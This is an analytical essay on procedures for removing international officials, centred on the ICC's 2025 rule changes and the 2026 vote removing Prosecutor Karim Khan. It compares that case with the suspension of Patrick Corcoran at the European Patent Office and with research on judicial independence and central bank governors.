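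The Assembly adopted the new rules by consensus on 5 December 2025. A case against the Prosecutor now has up to four stages. First, the IOM or an outside investigator establishes the facts. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the Court, treats "strictly necessary" as the test for using an outside investigator. Second, an ad hoc panel of legal experts appointed by the Assembly's presidency advises whether those facts amount to serious misconduct, less serious misconduct or neither. The panel does not gather evidence or recommend a penalty. Third, the Bureau considers the advice. Fourth, if the case gets that far, the Assembly votes.

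| Panel's advice | Bureau's view | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct or breach | Agrees | The Bureau recommends that the Assembly follow the advice, and the Assembly decides |
| Serious misconduct or breach | Disagrees | The Bureau recommends that the Assembly reject the advice, and the Assembly decides |
| Less serious misconduct, or none | Agrees | The Bureau imposes a reprimand or fine, or closes the case |
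| Less serious misconduct, or none | Finds serious misconduct or breach | The Bureau recommends removal, and the Assembly decides |

The panel can therefore send a case to the Assembly over the Bureau's objections, but it cannot stop one. When the accused is a judge, the other judges can. Einarsen calls the last row of the table a "back door to removal" because it lets the Bureau pursue an official whom the panel has cleared. He expects independent experts to hesitate to join a panel whose conclusions have so little effect. The issue arose in practice in 2026, when states removed Karim Khan although, as Laucci (2026) stresses, no judicial or disciplinary panel had found the allegations proved beyond reasonable doubt.

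The panel in Khan's case predated the amendments, but it too could only advise, as a Bureau record from the Assembly of States Parties (2025) confirms. FIDH compares such panels with the Court's Disciplinary Advisory Board, whose recommendations the Prosecutor and Registrar often reject in staff cases. Prosecutor Moreno-Ocampo rejected the board's recommendation in 2007, and the ILO tribunal held that ignoring the board had made the breach of the adviser's rights worse. The tribunal objected mainly to the Prosecutor's personal interest, so the ruling does not establish that such advice is binding, but it does suggest that a body rejecting expert advice should be ready to explain why.

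Einarsen's criticism fairly describes the new rules, but the amendments did not take away an existing veto. Before December 2025 the rules did not provide for a panel, and the Assembly could already disagree with the investigators. The states added expert advice that they were free to reject. The Prosecutor's procedure is therefore a very weak way of dividing the decision, though it might still be useful if rejecting the advice is politically embarrassing.

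A panel that works only from a file also lacks much of what makes judges good at finding facts. Karnavas criticises the panel in Khan's case on this ground in *The ICC at an Inflection Point*, doubting that anyone can judge from a dossier alone whether such accusations meet a criminal standard of proof. The three judges in 2006 at least spoke to the two people who knew what had happened. Under the 2025 rules, only the investigators are certain to speak to witnesses. If their report leaves a dispute between witnesses unresolved, the experts who might settle it cannot investigate, and the decision passes to diplomats.

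Even the qualifications for the panel reflect some doubt about judges. FIDH and other groups wanted members with experience of employment law, workplace investigations and sexual abuse, and did not think they had to be judges. The terms of reference for future panels allow judges, prosecutors, registrars and other experts with experience of administrative and misconduct tribunals, so it is no longer accurate to say that judges find the facts. Including other experts makes sense for harassment cases, since a judge who has spent decades on war crimes may know little about how a workplace complaint should proceed.

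#### One vote or two

The amended rules can also be read in different ways on what the Assembly decides. According to FIDH, it decides only whether to remove the Prosecutor, and if it refuses, the case returns to the Bureau, which must impose a lesser penalty. On this reading, the 21 states of the Bureau decide whether serious misconduct took place, and the other 104 cannot clear the Prosecutor.

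Einarsen thinks the Assembly must hold two votes. The first decides whether there was serious misconduct and needs two-thirds of the states present and voting. The second decides on removal and needs 63 states. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor and special adviser to Khan, reaches the same conclusion in *The Bureau Cannot Bind the ASP to a Finding of Serious Misconduct* (Opinio Juris, 2026). The new Rule 29 requires the "competent decision-maker" to refer less serious cases to the body that decides on lesser penalties. For the Prosecutor, that body is the Bureau. Heller argues that the decision-maker must therefore be the Assembly, since otherwise the Bureau would be referring cases to itself.

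Heller's reading fits the text better, despite his connection to Khan. Under that reading, if all 125 states voted yes or no, a finding of serious misconduct would need 84 votes, 21 more than removal. The finding would need more votes than removal whenever at least 95 states voted yes or no. With fewer states voting, the 63 votes required for removal would equal or exceed the number needed for the finding.

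Leaving the finding to the Bureau also raises a problem of representation. Heller calculates that the group of Western European and other states, which has 27 of the Court's 125 members, held eight of the Bureau's 21 seats in 2026. The 33 African members held five. The full Assembly does not have this imbalance, but its members know the evidence less well. FIDH reports that during Khan's case, states outside the Bureau received only a summary of the investigators' report.

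#### Changing the rules during a case

The states amended the rules while the investigation of Khan was under way. Jimenez Martinez, who works at Amnesty International and has written a history of the Assembly, argues in *Strengthening Internal Accountability at the International Criminal Court* (2026) that this was a serious mistake. He thinks the new rules are clearly better than the old ones, but he would have waited for the case to end and learned from it. He warns that the changes could lead to litigation at the ILO tribunal.

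The improvements he has in mind mostly concern fairness. The old rules gave an accused official a "full opportunity" to present and receive evidence, but did not expressly require anyone to hand over the investigators' report. Under the new rules, the official can respond to the allegations, propose witnesses, and see the panel's report, the investigation report and the evidence behind it. The new rules also protect confidentiality and require those in charge to take any further steps needed for fairness.

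The Rome Statute forbids applying an amended rule retroactively to the detriment of a person under investigation. Jimenez Martinez reasons that the new rules could apply to Khan because they improved his position. This is convincing for the right to see the evidence, but less convincing for the power to recommend removal against the panel's advice, which Einarsen regards as unjust to the Prosecutor. The states could have avoided the question by applying the new rules only to future complaints.

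### A suspended judge at the European Patent Office

The European Patent Office is a test case for a divided procedure in which judges have a real veto. Companies and inventors can appeal its patent decisions to its Boards of Appeal, whose members work as judges. Under Article 23 of the European Patent Convention, the Administrative Council, where the member states sit, can remove a board member during their five-year term only on serious grounds and only if the Enlarged Board of Appeal, the highest of the boards, proposes it. As with ICC judges, the states make the final decision, but only after judges have agreed.

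In December 2014 the Office's President, Benoît Battistelli, banned a board member, Patrick Corcoran, from the building on suspicion of spreading defamatory material about the Office's leadership. The Council suspended Corcoran the same month. In 2015 it extended the suspension until a final decision in the case and halved his salary, according to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *ILOAT Entscheidung 3960*. The Council also amended the staff rule on suspensions.

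The Council needed a proposal from the Enlarged Board to remove Corcoran. Two attempts to get one failed. In the third, the Enlarged Board planned a public hearing for June 2016. Shortly before the hearing, Battistelli wrote to the board's members that holding it in public would be unlawful. The members took the letter as a threat to their independence and asked the Council to distance itself from it. The Council did not do so clearly enough to satisfy them, and the Enlarged Board ended the case without proposing removal.

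The veto therefore worked as its drafters intended, and Corcoran kept the post. But nobody had decided whether the accusations were true. The Enlarged Board stopped because it could not judge the case freely, which shows that an executive can ruin its own case by interfering with the judges in a divided procedure. Battistelli's letter would have helped a guilty board member as much as an innocent one.

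Corcoran's victory also had little practical effect at first, because the suspension continued. The Wolters Kluwer commentary *Quo usque tandem, Battistelle* argues that suspending someone for several years of a five-year term is no different from removal, much as the EU Court of Justice held in the Latvian case. If that is right, then by suspending Corcoran, which required no judge's consent, the states achieved most of what Article 23 forbade them to do alone.

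On 6 December 2017 the ILO tribunal ruled for Corcoran in Judgments 3958 and 3960. The first dealt with Battistelli's measures, including the ban from the building, and the second with the prolonged suspension and the pay cut. An article on the website of SUEPO, the Office's staff union, reports that the tribunal found Battistelli had taken decisions despite a manifest conflict of interest. Kluwer Patent Blog's *The ILO is alive* (2017) interpreted the two judgments as blaming the President and the Council. At about the same time, a Munich court found no adequate grounds for suspicion on the related criminal charges.

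The tribunal ordered the Office to reinstate Corcoran immediately, which it could do because his post still existed and he still held it. Staff planned a demonstration after reports that the Office had kept him out of the building despite the ruling, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *International Labour Organisation Orders Reinstatement EPO Appeals Judge* (2017). The head of the Boards of Appeal, Carl Josefsson, then let him return. *Disciplinary incident at the European Patent Office*, a press article republished by the staff union SUEPO, called it a pyrrhic victory. Corcoran's term ended days later, at the end of the year, and the Council did not extend it.

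The ICC's amended rules have a similar gap. FIDH's account mentions no requirement that the panel agree before the Bureau suspends the Prosecutor. Einarsen thinks the panel must first find serious misconduct, because the Assembly's rules mention suspension only in the provision that applies after such a finding. His reading would give the panel a veto over suspension that it does not have over removal. That would be odd, but it would at least prevent states from sidelining a Prosecutor whom the panel had cleared. It would also rule out suspension during the investigation, when witnesses may need it most. A time limit on suspension, with a judge's approval for any extension, would deal with both problems better.

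It also matters whether judges can be reappointed. At the patent office, the Council that wanted Corcoran gone also decides, after consulting the President, whether members of the Enlarged Board get another term. The members resisted anyway, but a procedure should not depend on judges being willing to risk their jobs. ICC judges serve a single nine-year term, so neither the states nor the Prosecutor can offer them another in return for a recommendation.

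## The removal of the International Criminal Court's Prosecutor in 2026

Karim Khan's case was the first full test of the Court's procedure for removing its Prosecutor, in which outside experts advise and governments decide. Khan, a British barrister, took office in June 2021 for a nine-year term. On 24 July 2026, 82 of the Court's 125 member states voted to remove him over alleged sexual misconduct towards a woman on his staff. He denies wrongdoing, and three judges had reportedly advised that the evidence did not establish misconduct.

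The Court's rules make disciplinary cases confidential. The investigators' report, the judges' advice and the Bureau's reasons are unpublished, but journalists have seen some of these documents. The table separates what official bodies have confirmed from what is known only through leaks and unnamed diplomats.

| Date | Officially confirmed | Known only from press reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | A third party reports harassment allegations to the Court's oversight office | What the allegations were |
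| 11 December 2025 | UN investigators deliver their report | They found evidence of non-consensual sexual contact and of retaliation |
| 9 March 2026 | Three judges deliver their advice | They unanimously found no misconduct established beyond reasonable doubt |
| 1 April 2026 | Nothing | The Bureau votes 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to continue |
| 8 June 2026 | The Bureau suspends Khan and refers the case to the Assembly | It concluded that he had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer |
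| 24 July 2026 | 82 states find serious misconduct and a serious breach of duty, and remove him | 13 states vote against and 15 abstain |

### The oversight office closes the case

The woman's colleagues made the first report to the Independent Oversight Mechanism (IOM), the Court's investigators. Khan's lead counsel said in Opinio Juris' *An Interview with Sareta Ashraph, Lead Counsel for Karim Khan KC* that the woman did not know about it. She declined to file a complaint and would neither confirm nor deny what her colleagues had described. The IOM closed the matter within days, Just Security reported in August 2026.

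Laucci (2026) blames the IOM for most of what followed. It was then the only body with authority to investigate an elected official, and he argues that it could have done so without a formal complaint. He suspects that it feared a legal challenge because the Court had never written the IOM's mandate into its internal rules. The Court's bar association had pointed out that gap in February 2018, when Karim Khan was the association's president. Laucci is guessing at the IOM's motives, and a simpler explanation is that its investigators had a second-hand account that the alleged victim would not confirm.

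The allegations became public in October 2024, after an anonymous account on X posted details that included the woman's identity. On 28 October, Khan asked the IOM to investigate. The IOM instead told the Bureau that it would not object to outside investigators if the woman wanted them, given possible conflicts of interest. On 11 November the Assembly's President, Päivi Kaukoranta, announced that she was seeking an external investigation, and the UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) took it on. The Court's rules did not provide for external investigators until December 2025, when states added a rule and the investigation was almost finished.

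Khan continued to run his office for the first six months of the investigation, which reportedly covered claims that he had retaliated against staff there. He went on leave in May 2025, and his two deputies took over. In July, OIOS's leaders told Kaukoranta that the investigation was a priority and still under way, but could not say when it would end, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Agenda and decisions* (2025). In August, The Guardian reported that a second woman had accused Khan of sexual misconduct.

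### What the investigators and the judges reportedly concluded

The investigators delivered their report after thirteen months, and FIDH summarises press coverage of its leaked findings. The Guardian reported that the investigators found a factual basis for the woman's account, in which Khan's behaviour escalated to non-consensual sexual contact at his home, on work trips and at the Court. The New York Times reported that they also found evidence of retaliation against two employees who had passed on her allegations.

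Ashraph, who has read the report, describes it very differently. She counts 137 findings and says the conclusive ones concern undisputed matters, such as which jobs people held. She says the investigators set out conflicting facts on the disputed allegations and reached no conclusion about them. She also says no witness corroborated the allegation of sexual misconduct.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a complainant's statement is evidence, and investigators can find it credible enough to justify action without deciding that it is true. Laucci adds that OIOS normally works for the UN, where its investigators look for reasonable grounds to believe that misconduct occurred. The ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears the Court's employment disputes, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. OIOS may therefore have investigated as it usually does without making the findings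 the judges needed.

The Bureau had decided in June 2025 to appoint the three judges. Official records give only their regions, but Laucci (2026) named them in April:

- Leona Theron, of South Africa's Constitutional Court
- Paul Lemmens, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights who presides over the Council of Europe's administrative tribunal
- Seymour Panton, a Jamaican judge at the UN body that completes the work of its war crimes tribunals

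The judges could assess only the 5,000-plus pages of material that OIOS had given them. They were due to report in January 2026 but received an extension to 9 March, according to JusticeInfo's *What do we know of the investigation against Khan?*. Their 85-page advice reportedly concluded that the material did not establish misconduct or a breach of duty beyond reasonable doubt. This meant Khan could potentially return to work, according to an Associated Press report in Daily Excelsior, *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*.

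But the judges also reportedly wrote that they could not say definitively whether misconduct had occurred, because too many factual disputes remained open. They called trying to assess the findings "almost destined for fruitlessness". The Bureau had asked them to classify established facts, but almost none of the important facts had been established. FIDH notes that there are no reports of the judges asking the investigators to settle the disputes.

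### Whether diplomats overruled judges

Ashraph argues that the panel exonerated Khan and that diplomats had no right to replace its view with their own. The judges had spent three months on the evidence, while the governments on the Bureau had political interests in the result. She objects especially to proposals, made after the advice leaked, to apply a lower standard of proof. She also uses FIDH's own words against it, quoting its May 2025 statement that the legal assessment "cannot be undertaken by a political body".

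FIDH replies that the advice was never binding and was "not an exoneration", because the judges themselves had described obstacles to completing their task. Similarly, Kaukoranta said on 23 March that no decision had been taken and that nobody should draw conclusions from media speculation.

The records support FIDH's account of the panel's authority. In July 2025, eight months before the judges reported, Kaukoranta told the Bureau that the judges would advise it, not act in its place. The Bureau therefore did not reduce the panel to an advisory role in response to findings it disliked.

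Ashraph has the better argument about what the judges' answer meant. An employer that cannot prove a charge to the required standard normally has to drop it, even if the accused might be guilty. Judges who say they cannot tell whether misconduct occurred give the employer no grounds for dismissal, even though they have not declared the official innocent. To go further, the Bureau needed either better evidence or a good reason to read the existing evidence differently.

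Khan and the woman reportedly sent the Bureau written submissions in May 2026, but there is no public sign that its members questioned them or any other witness. OIOS had interviewed the witnesses but, if Ashraph is right, had not decided whom to believe. The judges and then the diplomats worked from written material. The people who made the finding on the main dispute therefore seem not to have heard the witnesses themselves.

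Laucci goes further and argues that the Bureau had no legal power to continue. Under the Assembly's Rule 81, the President convenes the Bureau when the panel advises that there was serious misconduct, and Einarsen agrees that this condition was not met. FIDH relies on Rule 82, which covers advice that there was no misconduct and lets the Bureau disagree. Laucci acknowledges a discrepancy between the rules but thinks that the Court's higher-ranking rules resolve it in Khan's favour. FIDH's reading seems more natural because Rule 82 expressly covers the situation that arose.

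Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev (2026), in *Removing the ICC Prosecutor*, take the more moderate position that the Bureau could depart from the advice, but needed strong legal reasons, set out in enough detail to survive a court challenge. The states may have received such reasons, but the public has not, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Bureau answered the judges or simply voted against their advice.

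### The Bureau's decision

The vote on 1 April was preliminary. According to diplomats who spoke to Middle East Eye, the motion stated that Khan might have committed some form of misconduct but did not specify which. Laucci's list of reported votes shows that none of the five African members supported the motion. Kenya, Senegal, Sierra Leone and South Africa voted against it, and Uganda abstained. The 15 in favour included Brazil, Chile, Japan and South Korea as well as European states, so Einarsen's description of the Bureau as "Western-dominated" is only partly accurate.

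On 8 June the Bureau referred the case to the Assembly by a two-thirds majority and suspended Khan. He had already been away for more than a year, so the main effect was that he could no longer choose to return. The National's *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan suspended over misconduct allegations* (2026) reported that the Bureau said its decision would stay confidential. The Bureau did not announce whether it had relied on the alleged sexual misconduct, the alleged retaliation or both. Khan's lawyers called the suspension unlawful and unsupported by evidence, according to Irish Legal News' *ICC prosecutor Karim Khan suspended pending misconduct investigation*.

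Reuters later saw Bureau documents and reported, in Aaj News' *ICC votes to dismiss prosecutor Karim Khan over misconduct*, that the Bureau thought Khan had had an inappropriate sexual relationship with a junior lawyer at the Court and should lose his job. If this wording is accurate, the Bureau could have avoided the hardest dispute in the file, which was whether she consented. A chief official can abuse a position of power by having a relationship with a subordinate even if nobody can establish that she did not consent. But the judges had reportedly found no misconduct of any kind, and the published leaks do not show how the Bureau dealt with that finding.

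### The vote in New York

The states met at UN headquarters and closed the debate to everyone else. Eleven of them had lost their votes because of unpaid dues. The Assembly restored the votes of all seven that asked, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026). In 2002, last-minute payments before the vote on the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate had led to allegations of vote-buying. In 2026, the seven restored votes could not have changed the result, since 75 votes would also have been enough.

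Khan did not attend the session in New York. Laucci writes that US sanctions prevented him from attending and regrets the choice of location, although FIDH reports that New York was practical because every member state already has diplomats at the UN. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev had argued before the session that Khan should be able to put his defence to all 125 states, since the Bureau represented only 21. The states did have his written submissions, and Kaukoranta's closing statement also listed the investigators' report, the underlying evidence and the panel's report among the material before them. States outside the Bureau had earlier received only a summary. A few days before the vote, governments could also watch a television interview with the woman, whom the judges advising them had never questioned.

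A motion that would have made removal harder failed in the morning, according to diplomats quoted in ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026). The diplomats did not give the motion's wording. Its supporters may have wanted to require a separate two-thirds vote on whether Khan had committed serious misconduct, which several lawyers had said the rules demanded, but this is an inference.

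The Assembly seems to have decided the finding and the removal in one vote, since Kaukoranta announced a single majority of 82 for both. Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev had wanted the finding to come first so that states could also choose less serious misconduct, or none. A combined vote denies states that choice. It probably did not change the result, because 82 votes would also have met a two-thirds threshold. Only the figure of 82 is official. The rest of the count comes from sources who spoke to AFP, in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026).

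| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 82 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of all members (the rule for removing the Prosecutor) | 63 of 125 | Removed |
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the rule some lawyers wanted for the finding) | 64 of 95 | Passed |
| Two-thirds of votes, counting abstentions | 74 of 110 | Passed |
| Two-thirds of all members (the rule for removing a judge) | 84 of 125 | Two votes short |

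The same vote would therefore not have removed a judge of the Court. The gap is small, though, and some of the 15 states that abstained might have voted for removal if their votes could have changed the outcome. Removing a judge also requires a recommendation from fellow judges, which would probably have been a bigger obstacle, since the only three judges known to have studied this file reportedly found that misconduct had not been established.

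The ballot was secret, and only Japan explained its position when the public session resumed. Its delegate said that Khan's conduct had undermined the Court's credibility and cited the treaty's requirement that a Prosecutor be of high moral character. This is close to the argument that governments should judge an official's fitness for office, though the Assembly formally based its decision on misconduct.

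### Arrest warrants for Israeli leaders and American sanctions

On 20 May 2024, seventeen days after the first report to the IOM, Khan asked the Court's judges for arrest warrants against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The judges issued them that November. The Trump administration later imposed sanctions on Khan and other Court officials. In July 2026, shortly before the vote, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the Court.

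Khan's lawyers have said that an orchestrated campaign targeted him because of the warrants. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers also pointed to the timing when it opposed his removal (IADL 2026). FIDH answers that no public evidence links the staff who raised the allegations to any plot. It also cites press reports that private intelligence firms in London spent months looking for ties between the woman and Israel and found none. She also did not file a complaint when the IOM asked in 2024, although someone recruited to bring down the Prosecutor presumably would have.

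Governments could still have used a sincere complaint for their own purposes. In *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform*, Schabas (2026), a professor of international law, says he thinks some did. He writes that some governments on the Bureau were angry about the Netanyahu warrant and that this was surely a factor. The Assembly declared in its decision that the case had nothing to do with the Court's investigations, a claim he considers impossible to verify and very unlikely. Einarsen suggests that Western politicians may have blamed Khan for the American sanctions. Laucci predicted in April that states would vote to appease Washington.

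The size of the majority suggests that the removal was not a purely Western operation. Even if every state in the Western European and Others Group voted for removal, more than 50 votes came from elsewhere. The West was not united either, as Norway's deputy foreign minister, Andreas Kravik, had publicly urged states to respect the judges' advice. The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands, whose government had more reason than most to defend the warrants, denied that the decision was a "political proxy vote".

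None of this rules out American influence, because Washington can put pressure on states in every region. But removing Khan gained the Court's opponents very little. The warrants remain in force, since only the Court's judges can withdraw them, and the deputy prosecutors have continued the investigation. According to The Citizen's *Criminal prosecutor Khan dismissed by ICC over sexual misconduct allegation* (2026), the State Department welcomed the result but called Khan "only one small cog" and said that its policy would not change. Governments may not have foreseen that reaction, so it is weak evidence of what they had hoped for.

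In the 2002 dismissal, the United States was a member of the chemical weapons inspectorate, led the campaign and wrote the complaints, whereas it is not a member of the Court, and the accusation against Khan came from staff. A government's motives matter less if the accusation is true, so it was very damaging that no independent body had settled the facts. If a court-like body had found against Khan after hearing the witnesses, the claim that his removal was political would have been much harder to sustain.

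### Whether the ILO tribunal can hear a removed Prosecutor

Khan's lawyer said after the vote that he would challenge the decision by every available legal means. The obvious place to bring a challenge is the ILO Administrative Tribunal, but it is uncertain whether the tribunal can hear his case. The Court's treaty provides no appeal against removal. The staff rules allow complaints to the tribunal, but they cover staff, and the Prosecutor is an elected official.

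Two earlier rulings leave the matter open. In Judgment 3359, the tribunal agreed to hear complaints from judges of the Court about their terms of appointment. In Judgment 4006, it considered but did not decide whether an official directly affected, such as the Prosecutor, could rely on the treaty's articles on removal and discipline. The IOM warned states in March 2023 that the tribunal might overrule an Assembly decision to remove someone, but the states did not settle what would happen then.

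Jimenez Martinez and Vasiliev doubt that a tribunal built for employment disputes can review a decision that is "as much constitutional as administrative". Khan has a reasonable answer in the tribunal's 2003 ruling on the chemical weapons inspectorate, which rejected similar objections. The Court could reply that its treaty, unlike the inspectorate's, expressly gives states the power of removal. But that power does not necessarily prevent the tribunal from reviewing how states used it.

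Laucci expects that the tribunal, if it took the case, would annul the removal and award substantial compensation, because nobody had proved the allegations beyond reasonable doubt. This seems too confident. Khan's case, unlike that of the inspectorate's head in 2002, involved an outside investigation, a panel of judges and a decision based on a ground in the treaty. He could also respond in writing more than once. The tribunal has said that its standard of proof should not be an "insuperable barrier" to disciplining staff.

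Khan's best argument would be the panel's advice. Ashraph cites a February 2026 ruling in which the tribunal gave considerable deference to an advisory committee that had done its job properly. The Court would have to show why the Bureau was entitled to reach a different conclusion, so the case would probably depend on reasons that are still secret. The panel judges' doubts about their task would help the Court, because the tribunal has less reason to defer to advisers who say they could not complete the work.

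Khan would be unlikely to get his job back even if he won a complaint at the tribunal. He had almost four years left in his term, but a complaint does not suspend his removal, and the states can elect a successor while the tribunal deliberates. The tribunal's usual ninety-day limit would have given him until about 22 October 2026 to file. In early September, Laucci was still describing an appeal as something Khan might lodge.

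Laucci also wrote that the Assembly had announced no timetable for electing a new Prosecutor. The last election took nearly 18 months. FIDH's *International Criminal Court Prosecutor’s removal* (2026) welcomed the decision but called for faster procedures, better protection for people who report misconduct, and independent checks on the candidates' past conduct.

### Schabas's proposal for a judicial finding first

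In August 2026 Schabas proposed that a judicial body, possibly a temporary panel of former judges of the Court, should establish the facts before states vote. The Assembly could decide on removal only if that body found serious misconduct or a serious breach of duty. Schabas wants the states to adopt this procedure before they choose the next Prosecutor, so that the new Prosecutor knows from the start how they could be removed.

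His main reason is that diplomats follow instructions. He writes that they would vote that the earth is flat if their governments told them to. Laucci makes a similar proposal and adds that an acquittal should bind the states completely. He notes that the independent experts who reviewed the Court in 2020 had already recommended something like it.

The proposal would fix the worst defect of the Khan case, as long as the new body could question witnesses. If a panel like the one in 2026 had held a veto, the case would have ended in March with the main dispute unresolved. Khan would have returned to lead an office where several people had accused him of serious wrongdoing, and neither side would have had a proper hearing.

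A real hearing has drawbacks. Khan's lawyers would probably have questioned the woman, and other staff might hesitate to report a superior if they expected to be questioned too. The case had already taken more than two years. A hearing could replace the panel's review of the file rather than add a stage, but disputes over witnesses and evidence would still take months.

The strongest objection comes from people who think states should judge fitness for office. If the judicial body required proof beyond reasonable doubt, an official who had probably abused a subordinate would keep the post, and governments could do nothing about it. Schabas does not specify a standard of proof. A lower standard would reduce this problem, but more innocent officials would be removed.

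Choosing the judges is also difficult. Former judges of the Court may want to protect its reputation, and governments that already know the accusation could pick a panel to suit them. The Bureau could have done this in 2025, but most of its members rejected the advice its panel gave, which is mildly reassuring. A list of judges chosen before any accusation would be safer.

Schabas also wants to make the Prosecutor less powerful. Important decisions, such as whom to seek warrants against, would need a majority vote among the Prosecutor and several deputies from different regions. Removing or intimidating one person would then achieve less. This change would not help staff who work for an abusive Prosecutor, but it would reduce the suspicion that governments are removing a Prosecutor to end an investigation.

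He thinks both reforms could be made through the Court's procedural rules without changing its treaty, but this is doubtful for the judicial veto. The treaty does not require a panel's consent before the Assembly votes to remove the Prosecutor, so a rule requiring it might contradict the treaty, which prevails over the rules. The states could avoid this problem by amending the treaty's article on removal, which needs no ratification and takes the same majority as changing the rules, two-thirds of all members.

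## Where the positions part: pressure on judges, proof and delay

Schabas wants a judicial body to find the facts before states vote on removing a Prosecutor. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on how well judges resist pressure, whether rules against dismissal keep officials in office, and how much harm comes from waiting for proof. Some evidence exists on each question, but much of it comes from national central banks and from courts that do not decide removals.

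### Are judges harder to pressure than delegations?

Diplomats vote as their governments instruct, so a powerful state can seek a vote by offering the government aid or threatening its trade. Supporters of removal by a court must believe that judges are much harder to influence. Supporters of removal by member states can accept some difference, but must think it too small to justify taking the decision away from governments. Supporters of a divided procedure must believe that a threat that works on the judges will often fail with the states, and vice versa. If the same threat worked on both, a second decision would add delay and very little protection.

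The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court are the most direct recent test. Before Khan requested the Israeli warrants, a dozen US senators warned him, "Target Israel and we will target you". In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people who help the Court investigate Americans or citizens of certain allies. The United States sanctioned Khan that month, six judges and the two deputy prosecutors between June and August, and two more judges in December. *What next for the International Criminal Court after ouster of its prosecutor?*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, also counts eleven officials, including eight of the Court's 18 judges.

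The sanctions freeze any assets the person has in the United States and forbid American companies to deal with that person. This affects judges' daily lives even in Europe. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, said that her credit cards had stopped working.

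There is no public sign that the sanctions changed a ruling. On 15 December 2025, when six judges were already under sanctions, the Court's appeal judges rejected an Israeli appeal in the Palestine investigation. Three days later Washington sanctioned two judges from the majority.

This is weak evidence because open defiance is easy to see, while a judge who quietly delays a decision or a good candidate who decides not to stand for election leaves no trace. The sanctioned judges had also committed themselves publicly before Washington acted, so backing down would have been humiliating. A judge who has not yet ruled may find it easier to give way.

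Governments have a mixed record of resisting American pressure too. According to BIICL, Chad cited a request from the United States when it became the fifth state to announce plans to leave the Court. Chad may have had other reasons, and most members have stayed, but this is a clearer case of giving way than any known among the judges.

A government can spread the effects of American pressure over a whole country, whereas a sanctioned judge bears them personally and can do little about them alone. The Court's President has asked the EU to use its blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Judges may therefore need support from other governments to resist pressure from one.

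#### Reappointment and published votes

Sanctions are unusual, and the ordinary way to influence an international judge is to decide whether the judge gets another term. Dunoff and Pollack (2017), in *The Judicial Trilemma*, used interviews with current and former judges to examine how four courts deal with this pressure. They argue that a court can have at most two of three things in full: independence, accountability through reappointment, and transparency about how each judge voted. A government that can both see a judge's vote and block another term can punish the judge for that vote, which is much harder if it lacks either power.

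| Court | Term | Can outsiders see how each judge voted? |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes |
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | No |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Often, through separate opinions |
| World Trade Organization's Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | No, dissents were anonymous |

On this reasoning, the EU Court of Justice was fairly well protected when it ruled on the Latvian governor. Latvia could decline to renominate its own judge, but it could not know how that judge had voted. The Appellate Body shows the limits of secrecy. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, citing rulings by panels he had sat on. It later blocked all appointments, and by December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear new appeals.

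The International Criminal Court gives its judges single terms and publishes their votes, a combination that should protect them from their own governments. But the published votes also helped the United States choose which judges to sanction. A panel deciding on a removal could avoid this by issuing one unsigned opinion, but that would make it harder to see whether a judge was biased.

Voting studies give moderate support to the case for trusting judges. In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Voeten (2008) analysed dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, where the judge from the accused country always sits on the case. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments, but none that judges systematically used cases to act on geopolitical grievances. Judges differed most clearly in how readily they deferred to governments in general. A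 biased national judge also has limited influence, with one of seven votes in an ordinary chamber or one of 17 in the Grand Chamber.

In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights replaced six-year renewable terms with single terms of nine years. Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, studied judges' votes and found that they became more independent of their governments when they could not seek another term. This is better evidence than a comparison between courts, because much else about the court stayed the same.

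Governments can still influence a court by choosing its judges. Voeten's earlier study, *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* (2007), used minority opinions to place judges on a scale from restrained to activist. It found that governments more favourable to European integration tended to appoint more activist judges. This is another reason to choose the members of a removal panel before any accusation is made.

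None of these judges was deciding whether to remove an international official. The most relevant test would compare how removal panels and delegations respond to the same outside pressure, but there have been far too few cases. Researchers could compare the votes of the eight sanctioned judges with those of their colleagues, before and after the sanctions, but there would be few rulings to compare, and Washington did not choose the eight at random. For now, the evidence favours judges who serve single terms over delegations, but it does not favour judges who need the accusing governments to reappoint them.

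### Do legal protections keep officials in office?

Removal by a court is worthwhile only if governments obey the rules. Its supporters must believe that a strict removal clause makes early departures rarer, and that officials behave more independently as a result. A sceptic can believe that governments get rid of unwanted officials anyway, by forcing resignations or changing the law. Supporters of a divided procedure must take a position between these two, since their procedure protects nobody if states can bypass the judges.

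Economists have studied this question for central bank governors because dismissals are fairly easy to count. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It scores each central bank's legal independence, including the governor's term and the rules on dismissal, and separately measures how often the governor changed. Argentina had the highest turnover, at 0.93 governors a year, or about one every 13 months.

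In rich countries, greater legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. The natural explanation is that written protections meant less where governments often ignored them. Turnover is a crude measure of independence, though, because a governor who stays for twenty years may be independent or may do whatever the finance minister asks.

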